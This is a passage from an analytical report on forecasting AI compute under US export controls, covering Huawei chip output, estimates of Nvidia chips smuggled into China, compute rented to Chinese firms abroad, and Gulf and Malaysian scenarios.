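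The forecasts differ much less on Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's. McGuire's high case was 5% for 2025 and 4% for 2026, and the top of Epoch AI's range for 2026 is 6%. Nvidia makes so much more compute that doubling Huawei's output moves the share by only a few percentage points. Uncertainty in chip counts therefore has little effect on forecasts of China's lag behind the leaders, but it greatly affects forecasts of when China will reach a fixed amount of compute, since 800,000 Ascends are worth about 550,000 H100e and 200,000 are worth at most 150,000.

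### Does denying chips speed up Chinese production?

Jensen Huang has argued for years that export bans help Huawei by giving it Nvidia's customers. Blablová and Rahman quote Huang describing China as "right behind us" and report his estimate that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 90% before the controls to 50% by May 2025. After the H20 ban, Chinese data-centre companies sped up their testing of Huawei's chips, according to KrASIA. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which developers who can't get Nvidia chips write software for Huawei's Ascend chips, their complaints help Huawei fix its tools, and better tools attract more developers.

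Patel and colleagues reply that China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, and would keep building one whatever chips the US sold it. China's 2017 AI plan had already listed hardware as a weakness. McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind, since its 2026 chips have less processing power than the 910C. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Huang wants to sell chips to China, while McGuire and SemiAnalysis openly argue for keeping the controls.

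Much of the argument over whether export controls increase Chinese chip production confuses two kinds of control. A ban on finished chips raises demand for Huawei's chips, while a ban on memory and chipmaking equipment limits how many Huawei can make. As long as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the limit, losing access to Nvidia chips raises prices and lengthens waiting lists for Ascends but has almost no effect on output through about 2027. Later, the extra revenue and better software could lead to new capacity, though the evidence for this is thin. Huawei's equipment purchases rose steeply after 2022, but it is hard to tell how much the chip restrictions contributed because the equipment restrictions and Beijing's subsidies arrived in the same years.

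Beijing's behaviour weakens the case that Washington's ban drives the switch to domestic chips. Twice, Washington reopened sales and Chinese officials held the chips back, so Chinese chipmakers had a protected market whether or not the US allowed exports.

A ban that might end next quarter gives a Chinese company less reason to switch from Nvidia's software to Huawei's than a ban that has lasted for years. The choice resembles Bernanke's main example, in which an energy cartel might collapse at any time. Companies don't know whether to buy machines that save energy or machines that use it freely, so they buy neither until they learn more. Bernanke adds that uncertainty delays investment only when it is likely to be resolved soon. A scheduled decision, such as the expiry of a suspension, should therefore cause more waiting than a general sense that policy is unpredictable. State-funded factories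 may not respond to this uncertainty.

A forecaster can model an export ban's effect on domestic chip production as a percentage increase in output that begins after a delay and grows while the ban lasts. In this illustration, a ban cuts imports by 500,000 H100e a year. Domestic output would grow by 50% a year without the ban, and the ban adds nothing to it in the first year, 10% in the second and 20% in the third.

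| Year of the ban | Domestic output without the effect (H100e) | Imports lost | Output gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,500,000 | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 2,250,000 | 500,000 | 450,000 |
| Total | 4,750,000 | 1,500,000 | 600,000 |

After three years, the ban leaves the country with 900,000 H100e less than it would otherwise have. To break even by then, the ban would have to raise domestic output by 25% in the second year and 50% in the third. If the gain stays at 20%, the country comes out ahead in the sixth year, assuming the lost imports stay constant. If they grew 2.5-fold a year, like world sales, the gain would never make up for them.

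The size of the lost imports matters as much as the size of the boost to domestic production. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Beijing let in only a small fraction of that, so a new American ban would cut off few imports, and even a modest boost to domestic production could outweigh the loss. Forecasters should therefore base the lost imports on an estimate of what would really have arrived, and apply the boost only to whichever input is limiting production that year.

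## Estimating smuggled chips

Chinese companies that lose legal imports can replace some of them with smuggled chips, so a ban's effect on their compute depends partly on how many chips are smuggled. Nobody reports the total, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that prosecutors, customs officers and journalists find. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100e (median) had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and domestic production add up to about 1.36 million H100e, so smuggled chips could make up between 18% and 54% of the compute in China.

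### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI estimated smuggled chips in two ways, by counting them as they leave the legal supply chain and by counting them as they reach buyers in China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes both points, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with a database of cases from 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI compiled from indictments and press investigations. The database omits attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90% of the compute.

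| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, worth $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |

Neither large case is settled. The Super Micro indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it specifies only $510 million worth that arrived. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at the company's sites. The Megaspeed figure is the difference, and nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 are in China.

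Epoch AI therefore discounts the cases. It counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, then takes off roughly another 20% because reports can be wrong. Finally it divides by the detection rate, the share of diverted compute that investigators and journalists have uncovered. Its median for that rate is about 25%. With the midpoint of each range, the sum is:

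0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000 H100e

Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws every uncertain input at random. It gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate is a guess by analogy. Epoch AI considered estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments too. The range runs from 10% to 80% (a footnote says 60%), and the choice matters more than anything in the database:

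| Detection rate | Smuggled through 2025, other inputs at their midpoints (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The extreme rates alone reproduce almost the whole of Epoch AI's interval. Better chip counts for the known cases would barely narrow it.

Detection also takes time. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer in the Super Micro case long before the indictment made the allegations public. Chips smuggled in late 2025 have had less time to be detected than those smuggled in early 2024, so applying the same detection rate to both years probably understates smuggling in 2025.

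### Counting sellers in China

Selling US-controlled chips is legal within China, so sellers advertise openly and reporters can count them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumed that the true number could be half or double that, a range of 38 to 150. It put each distributor's volume at 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

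Epoch AI reused both ranges for 2024 and widened the number of sellers to 20 to 200 for 2025. The middle of the 2024 ranges, measured in ratios, is about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips a year each:

75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips

Epoch AI also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that users import the rest themselves. Dividing the sellers' total by 0.82 gives about 143,000 chips for 2024. The simulated figure is higher because a few very large sellers raise the average well above the median. The resale estimate for both years combined has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

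If reporters have overestimated one seller's volume, they have probably overestimated others'. Epoch AI accounts for this by giving all 75 sellers a shared random shock on top of their individual variation. Treating the sellers as independent would make most of their errors cancel, so the total would look far too certain.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces themselves. They found 57 listings for servers, averaging about 1,200 chips each where the seller gave a quantity, and 75 for individual cards, averaging 400:

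57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This is roughly the implied stock of 100,000 H100s they report for December 2024. They place little weight on the estimate because some listings are probably fake and the largest sales are unlikely to appear online.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to diversion because indictments include specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is above the 615,000 midpoint of the two medians despite the extra weight on diversion, which has the lower median. This is because both distributions have long upper tails, so a very high draw from either one raises the average.

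Averaging also narrows the interval, and its lower end, 290,000, is higher than that of either method. The narrowing is justified if the two methods make unrelated errors, but they share some of their evidence. Five cases in the diversion database also appear in the resale evidence, and some of the chips on sale in China in mid-2025 may have been in Super Micro servers that the indictment already covers.

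A more cautious approach treats the two as competing estimates and mixes their distributions. With an assumed 60% weight on the diversion estimate and a lognormal curve fitted to each, the median is about 590,000 H100e and the 90% interval runs from 190,000 to 1.9 million. The median falls by only a tenth, but the top of the interval is now ten times the bottom, up from five and a half times.

### Why three estimates don't make three checks

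The published estimates look fairly consistent:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 chips, or about 103,000 H100e | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 663,000 H100e |

(Epoch AI's two years don't add up to its total because medians of skewed distributions don't add.)

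ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from Grunewald and Fist, so those two cells show the same estimate. ChinaTalk also counted each chip as one H100e, but Epoch AI reads the CNAS model as including many older A100s, which each count as about a third of an H100e. Correcting for the A100s would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both relied on the Super Micro indictment and the same Financial Times investigation. The indictment raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for the year by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's resale estimate also takes its ranges from Grunewald and Fist, so an error in the 2024 press count of sellers would bias all three estimates in the same direction.

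The estimates differ more over the kinds of chips smuggled than over the number. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their total compute tripled. It estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and a B200 is worth about 2.5 H100e. ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

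Smuggling routes also seem to have changed. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that small resellers were the only major channel in 2024, and a 20% chance that cloud companies acting as fronts were a second one. The two cases that dominate Epoch AI's database both involve very large purchases by companies in Southeast Asia, so a model based on small resellers is probably a poor guide to 2025 and later.

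### A test from customs records

Goods that cross a border should be recorded as exports by one country and imports by the other. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two records. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

Smuggling would produce this pattern. Someone moving controlled chips out of Malaysia has a reason to hide them from Malaysian officials but much less to fear from Chinese customs, since the American controls aren't Chinese law. Malaysia has also required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

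The three largest dollar totals in Epoch AI's evidence imply 44,000 to 65,000 H100e per billion dollars, depending on the mix of chips and whether the price is wholesale or resale. At those rates, the $3.2 billion gap corresponds to 140,000 to 210,000 H100e, or about 21% to 32% of the 660,000. Smaller cases involving H100s imply 40,000 H100e or less per billion dollars, so the gap would correspond to fewer H100e if it consists mainly of older chips.

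This comparison of trade records is the best independent evidence available because it uses none of the press reports or indictments. Juniewicz also wrote the April estimate, but from different data. The comparison is only a consistency check. Import values include freight, which could explain a few percent of the gap but not a sixfold difference. Goods shipped through a third country can also be listed under different trading partners in the two sets of records, and a server may contain no controlled chips.

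The comparison also misses other routes and any shipment that both countries recorded as something else. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million falsely declared as electrical components, a seizure equal to about 0.4% of the gap.

Imports into a transit country are weaker evidence of smuggling than a mismatch. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% on a year earlier. The article raised the possibility of smuggling, but Malaysian data centres were also buying ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, so ordinary stockpiling could also explain the surge.

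Some evidence shows access to chips but not how many were smuggled. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but developers could have rented those chips abroad. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and counted only chips the documents named. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

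### What happened during the H20 ban

The April 2025 ban on H20 sales is the best natural experiment on how smuggling responds to policy. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reports the Financial Times' finding that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion of B200s, H100s, H200s and other restricted processors in the three months before Washington agreed to resume H20 sales. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents.

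Before the ban, Nvidia had been delivering about 74,000 H100e of H20s every three months. The smuggled chips would therefore have replaced around 60% of the lost processing power, but a smaller share of the lost memory bandwidth.

It is less clear whether the ban caused those sales. Epoch AI assigns a third of its 2024 total to the last quarter of that year. That is about 52,000 H100e, more than the newspaper documented during the ban. The newspaper presumably missed some sales, so actual sales during the ban could have been much higher. But B200s were also becoming widely available in spring 2025, which would have increased smuggled compute even without the ban. Epoch AI's 2025 figures can't settle the question, because its model raises the ceiling on sales per seller from 12,000 to 40,000 chips a year for the ban period.

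Epoch AI reports that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall once Washington lifted the H20 restriction. Beijing then held the chips back, and it is unclear whether the smugglers' sales recovered. The evidence suggests that smuggling rises when legal sales stop, but it is little help in estimating by how much.

### Modelling smuggling when the rules change

Estimating smuggling as a fixed share of legal imports is misleading when a government stops legal sales, because the estimate falls to nearly zero just when buyers most want smuggled chips. Forecasters may still use this method because figures for legal imports are much easier to find than figures for smuggling.

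A better simple model links smuggling to unmet demand:

smuggled chips = a × (1 − e) × (demand − domestic chips − legal imports)

a is the share of unmet demand that buyers would try to fill with smuggled chips, and e is the share of those attempts that enforcement stops by seizure or deterrence. If legal and domestic supply covers all demand, smuggling is zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese buyers want 2 million H100e in a year and Chinese factories supply 1 million. Legal imports are 500,000 if sales are open and 50,000 if they are closed. With a at 50% and e at 40%, buyers obtain 30% of their unmet demand from smugglers. A fixed-share model that also uses 30% gives the same answer for the open year:

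| H100e | Open year | Closed year |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Unmet demand | 500,000 | 950,000 |
| Smuggled, at 30% of legal imports | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| Smuggled, from unmet demand | 150,000 | 285,000 |
| Smuggled, from unmet demand, if enforcement stops 70% | 75,000 | 143,000 |

Closing sales cuts the total inflow of foreign chips by 585,000 H100e with the fixed share. The cut is 315,000 H100e with the demand model, in which extra smuggling replaces 30% of the lost imports.

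Smuggling can still fall in a closed year if the government also tightens enforcement. Raising e from 40% to 70% would bring the closed-year figure to 143,000, slightly below the open-year figure at 40%. The government may be attempting something like this. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* connects the November 2026 licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to reports that companies in Malaysia and Singapore had supplied restricted chips to China. Smugglers might move to other countries, so the new rules could raise e by much less than their scope suggests.

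The model's weakest assumption is that a legal chip satisfies as much demand as a smuggled one with the same H100e. In 2024 Chinese buyers could buy H20s legally, and reportedly received about a million, yet smugglers still brought in roughly 159,000 H100e of better chips. If legal imports satisfy only half as much demand per H100e as smuggled chips, the smuggling estimate rises to 225,000 for the open year and about 293,000 for the closed year. Closing sales then increases smuggling by 30% instead of 90%. Licensing a strong chip should therefore reduce smuggling more than licensing a weak one.

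The value of e may also depend on which government closes the market. When Beijing restricts imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, smugglers may have to get past Chinese customs as well, which would justify a higher e.

Forecasters can't tell from prices alone whether smuggling has risen or fallen. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. The tripling of H200 server prices in mainland China could be due to more unmet demand, which raises smuggling, or stricter enforcement, which lowers it. Forecasters also need a measure of quantity, such as an updated version of the customs comparison.

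Smuggled chips should also have a higher retirement rate in the compute stock. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters built from them, and nobody knows how well other engineers can repair them.

### What pending cases could change

Ting-Wei Sun, a former Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know of the scheme.

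Evidence from a trial could establish how many of the servers reached China. The effect on the midpoint calculation, which gave 612,000 H100e, would be large. An investigation of Megaspeed's missing chips could matter about as much:

| Finding | Diversion estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Only $510 million of Super Micro servers reached China | 366,000 |
| All $2.5 billion did | 725,000 |
| None of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China | 434,000 |
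| All of them did | 790,000 |

These figures keep the detection rate at 25%, but a forecaster shouldn't do that automatically when new cases appear. Prosecutors recently charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. Assuming the Super Micro mix of chips, that is about 17,000 H100e, and applying the formula adds 54,000 to the estimate. But if the estimate already counted those servers as undetected, the total should stay the same and the detection rate should rise. Any servers shipped in 2026 would count toward a different year's estimate.

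New cases can also overlap with old ones. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026, reportedly including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If the Taiwanese and American cases cover some of the same servers, adding the cases together would count those servers twice. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes five American prosecutions, which also need to be checked for overlap.

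Analysts could eventually use the overlap between cases to estimate the detection rate instead of guessing it. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking one sample and counting how many marked animals turn up in the next. If two investigations each identified 20 brokers and 10 names appeared on both lists, the implied total would be 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40 brokers, of whom the investigators would have found 30. With only two names in common, the implied total would be 200. The method assumes that the lists are independent, so it would underestimate the hidden trade if two sets of charges grew out of the same investigation.

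## Estimating compute in third countries

Nvidia found about 86,000 of Megaspeed's processors at Megaspeed's own sites, so no smuggling estimate includes them, but Chinese developers may still have used some of them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) repeats a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company that the US government has linked to Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

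A forecast for Malaysia has to separate the compute that Malaysian companies, universities and agencies can use from the compute that data centres in Malaysia rent to Chinese companies. Export rules can move the two in opposite directions. If the US government stops a Johor data centre from serving Alibaba, Chinese companies lose compute, but Malaysian customers may find the same chips easier to rent.

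### Location, owner and user

Forecasters can assign a chip to the country where it is installed, the country where its owner has its headquarters, or the country of the company that uses it. These often differ:

| Example | Location | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents | Malaysia | United States | China |
| Megaspeed chip in Johor that works for Alibaba | Malaysia | Singapore | China |
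| Chip in Abu Dhabi that a local company owns and uses | UAE | UAE | UAE |
| Chip that smugglers moved from Malaysia to China | China | China | China |

Each column adds up to the world total, but a forecaster who mixes columns can count chips twice. Epoch AI's data on chip owners assign chips to the country where the owner is headquartered, so the American total includes Oracle's chips in Malaysia. A Malaysian total based on location also includes them, so adding the two totals counts them twice.

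Compute by user follows from compute by location:

compute a host country can use = chips located there − chips rented to foreign customers + chips its own users rent abroad

Rented and smuggled chips can be added together in China's total because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. However, the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips could be counted twice, as both smuggled and rented. If a simulation run places 40,000 of them in China, at most 10,000 can be available for rent in Southeast Asia.

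### National shares from import records

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, so customs records show which country they go to next. In October 2026, Epoch AI used these records to estimate each country's share of AI compute. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

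The American share of the world's AI compute is growing. It reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news summary of the data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, so its average chip has a little over half the computing power of the average chip worldwide.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates total sales from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. The 18% share is then 3.6 million H100e, or perhaps 4 million, since the American share was lower before 2026. That figure has to cover Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

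Customs records show where chips arrive, but some chips are then shipped to another country. If all of the roughly 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China passed through third countries, and Epoch AI's figures don't correct for this, about a sixth of the compute recorded in third countries is actually in China.

### Believing the Diffusion Rule in January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule would have placed every country in a worldwide licensing system. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists 18 favoured destinations, namely the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and 14 other allies. Certain buyers there would have had to certify that they would not pass chips, or cloud access to them, to anyone outside the group. Above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS would have had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, would have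 stayed closed.

Everyone else fell in between, including the Gulf states, India and Malaysia. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap for each of these countries at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double that.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also created exceptions and expanded a scheme for approving trusted data-centre operators, so the cap was less strict than it looked. American cloud companies could build beyond a country's cap if they kept at least half of their compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one capped country. A hypothetical operator with 3 million H100e could have put 210,000 in Malaysia, four times the national cap. Approved local companies could also apply for larger allocations.

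A forecaster who treated the cap as an upper limit in January 2025 would have predicted 50,000 to 100,000 H100e each for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by the end of 2027. By November 2025 the US government had authorised one company in each country to buy more than that. The forecast would also have missed the rush of imports into Malaysia before the rule's compliance date. For India, the size of the error depends on demand. If Indian buyers outside the exempt routes wanted only 40,000 H100e by 2027, the cap would not have affected the forecast. If they wanted 200,000, it would have reduced the forecast to a quarter of the correct figure.

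A forecaster who believed the Diffusion Rule would take effect would also have expected Chinese companies to lose their rented chips. TechSpot explains that the rule would have treated leasing restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers as a violation. After the government dropped it, leasing became a central way for Alibaba and ByteDance to use advanced Nvidia hardware. Washington restricted leasing again in November 2026, so the forecaster would have been right about what it wanted to control but wrong about the timing, since most of the rule's duties would have begun eighteen months earlier.

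A forecast that weighted both policies by their probability would have done better. For illustration, if Malaysia had a 60% chance of getting 50,000 H100 equivalents under the cap and a 40% chance of getting 300,000 without one, the mean forecast would be 150,000.

### The Gulf deals, from announcement to delivery

The Gulf states need American licences for advanced chips with or without the Diffusion Rule, because they belong to Country Group D:4, which the October 2023 rule covered. Their announced deals therefore needed licences before the chips could be delivered, and in the UAE the licensed quantities were far below the announced total. Each GB300 counts as one B300 in this table.

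| Date | Stage | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Preliminary US–UAE agreement, as reported | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 | 1.9 million a year, 380,000 of it for G42 |
| May 2025 | Nvidia and the Saudi company Humain announce a first order | 18,000 GB300s | 68,000 |
| September 2025 | Licences for Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
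| November 2025 | Licences for G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | 133,000 each |
| By November 2025 | Chips Microsoft already had in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | 6,800 |

G42's licence covered about a third of the company's share for one year under the reported agreement. Microsoft's installed chips, most of them shipped under Biden administration licences, came to less than 1% of the annual total reported in headlines. A forecaster who entered 1.9 million H100e for the UAE in 2025 would have overestimated by a factor of hundreds.

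The last stage, installation, depends on buildings and power as well as licences. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A Gulf forecast should therefore start from licensed quantities, add a delay for installation and give little weight to the large announced totals.

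Four fifths of the chips in the reported agreement were for American companies building in the UAE, so the agreement would raise the country's share of the world's compute far more than the compute its own developers could use.

### The rule in force since November 2026

The remote-access rule has two licence requirements. One depends on who uses a data centre and applies to sites anywhere abroad that supply significant compute to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries. The other depends on the destination and covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt from the destination requirement if the seller files reports, but they still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

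| Data centre | Licence because of its users? | Licence because of its location? |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No | No, with reporting |
| American-owned, in Malaysia, trains models for ByteDance | Yes | No, with reporting |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia, local customers | No | Yes |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan, large contract with Tencent | Yes | No |
| Indian-owned, in India, local customers | No | No |
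| Emirati-owned, in Abu Dhabi, local customers | No | Yes, under the restored older rule |
| In the United States, rents to a Chinese company | No | No |

The last row describes an important gap. In the Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) explains that selling chips to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. When Tan wrote, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to cover remote access directly.

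Almost any cluster for training large models exceeds the threshold of about 760 H100s, or 200 B300s. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies across linked data centres, which share work over a network as one system. A hundred unconnected sites with 750 H100e each would stay below it and together provide 75,000 H100e, though training one large model across them would be difficult.

The rule is less severe than a ban. Officials review data-centre applications case by case, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. The exemption matters because ByteDance runs some of the largest of these systems. The chips used for them can also train language models, and cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run.

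The Bureau of Industry and Security says that data centres that already served Chinese companies "face future export restrictions" if they continue without a licence after the 90-day period ends on 17 February 2027. The stated penalty applies to future chip purchases, so a data centre with no plans to expand may have little to lose by continuing. A data centre that starts serving large Chinese customers later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips before the rule.

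### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so the estimates are far apart:

| Estimate | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | 670,000 | Rentals that journalists and others have reported |
| ChinaTalk | About 1 million | Simulation from uncertain inputs |
| King, upper bound | 9 million | All compute available for commercial rent |

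King calculates the upper bound by starting with the 20 million H100e sold and subtracting sales to buyers without cloud businesses, sales to China and the compute that leading American laboratories use. The result is the amount the Chinese companies could rent if they were the only customers. At least 5 million H100e of it would have to be in the United States, because all third countries together have about 4 million. King considers 670,000 the likelier figure, if the reports behind it are accurate.

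Rentals of 670,000 to 1 million H100e would have been 3% to 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. They would raise China's share from about 10%, counted by where chips are located, to 13–15%, counted by who uses them. King calculates that ChinaTalk's rental figure would increase China's compute by at least 80%, but the increase is 56% when measured against ChinaTalk's own estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China. Because the percentage depends on the estimate of China's domestic compute, a forecaster should quote the number of rented chips first.

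Individual deals are better documented but mostly small. The Shanghai company INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider. At 2.5 H100e per chip, these two deals add up to 43,000 H100e, about 6% of King's lower bound, so the total depends on a few very large customers.

ByteDance is probably the largest Chinese renter of compute abroad. An early report that it rented Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States, repeated in TweakTown's *Loophole*, came from anonymous sources. SemiAnalysis has since identified ByteDance as Oracle's biggest customer, and the companies' largest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, may eventually reach 250,000 B300e, or 950,000 H100e. That planned capacity exceeds King's entire lower bound. ByteDance also rents B200s from Aolani, a Malaysian cloud company,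 according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. Nvidia replied that the export rules were designed to let clouds operate outside controlled countries.

Megaspeed's case is harder to classify. C4ADS puts its Nvidia imports at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025 and found that some of its owners may have ties to China. If a Chinese parent company turned out to control Megaspeed, its purchases would have needed licences all along. On 24 November 2026 Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities. If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia located have the same average computing power as the missing ones, they amount to about 190,000 H100e. They remain in the host countries' stock, but a forecaster can't assume that anyone will be able to use them in 2027.

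Forecasts also need to discount rented compute because access to it can be unreliable. Chinese developers have been negotiating for Nvidia's newer Rubin systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, but Tom's Hardware points out that tenants share capacity and depend on the provider's schedule. Long contracts reduce that risk, though they don't protect tenants from a change in the law. Carnegie's Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's compute for five to seven years.

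### Malaysia in 2027, with and without enforcement

Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia has 117 data centres with a combined maximum electricity demand of 23,500 megawatts. This figure is a poor guide to the country's AI compute because many of the data centres are used for other work and much of the demand is still to come. At an assumed 0.6 kilowatts per H100e, 23,500 megawatts would power about 39 million H100e, almost twice the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

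Suppose that Malaysia starts 2027 with 1 million H100 equivalents. Chinese companies rent 500,000, other foreign companies use 400,000, and Malaysian users have 100,000. Before the rule, operators planned to add 800,000 during the year, with 400,000 for Chinese customers, 350,000 for other foreigners and 50,000 for Malaysians. These numbers are illustrative, but a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved half of some future capacity for Chinese clients.

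If nobody enforces the rule, everything arrives as planned. If Washington enforces it, assume that:

- officials license a fifth of the new chips for Chinese customers, or 80,000
- a fifth of existing Chinese rentals end, which frees 100,000 H100e, of which 80,000 go to other foreigners and 20,000 to Malaysians
- licensing delays cut additions for other foreigners to 300,000 and for Malaysians to 25,000

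| H100e | Start of 2027 | End of 2027, not enforced | End of 2027, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 500,000 | 900,000 | 480,000 |
| Other foreign companies | 400,000 | 750,000 | 780,000 |
| Malaysian users | 100,000 | 150,000 | 145,000 |
| Total in Malaysia | 1,000,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,405,000 |

Enforcement cuts the compute in Malaysia by 22%, but it cuts Chinese rentals by 47% and Malaysian use by 3%. Applying the 22% to every user would therefore understate the loss to Chinese renters and overstate the loss to Malaysian users. Just under half of the planned additions do not arrive, which is consistent with the former manager's warning that up to half of signed capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

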